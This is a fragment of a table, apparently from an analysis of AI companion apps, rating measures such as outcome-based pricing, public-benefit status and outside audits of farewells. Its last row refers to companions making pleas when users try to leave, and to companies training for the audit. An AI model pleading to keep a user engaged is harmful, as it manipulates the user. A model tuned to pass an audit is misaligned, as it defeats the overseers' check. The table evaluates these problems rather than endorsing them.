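| Outcome-based pricing | 2 | None for companions | No clear lasting outcome to charge for |
| Public-benefit status | 5 | Very weak, from one app | Allows restraint without requiring it |
| Outside audits of farewells | 5 | Good at finding pleas; none on deterrence | Companies can train for the test |
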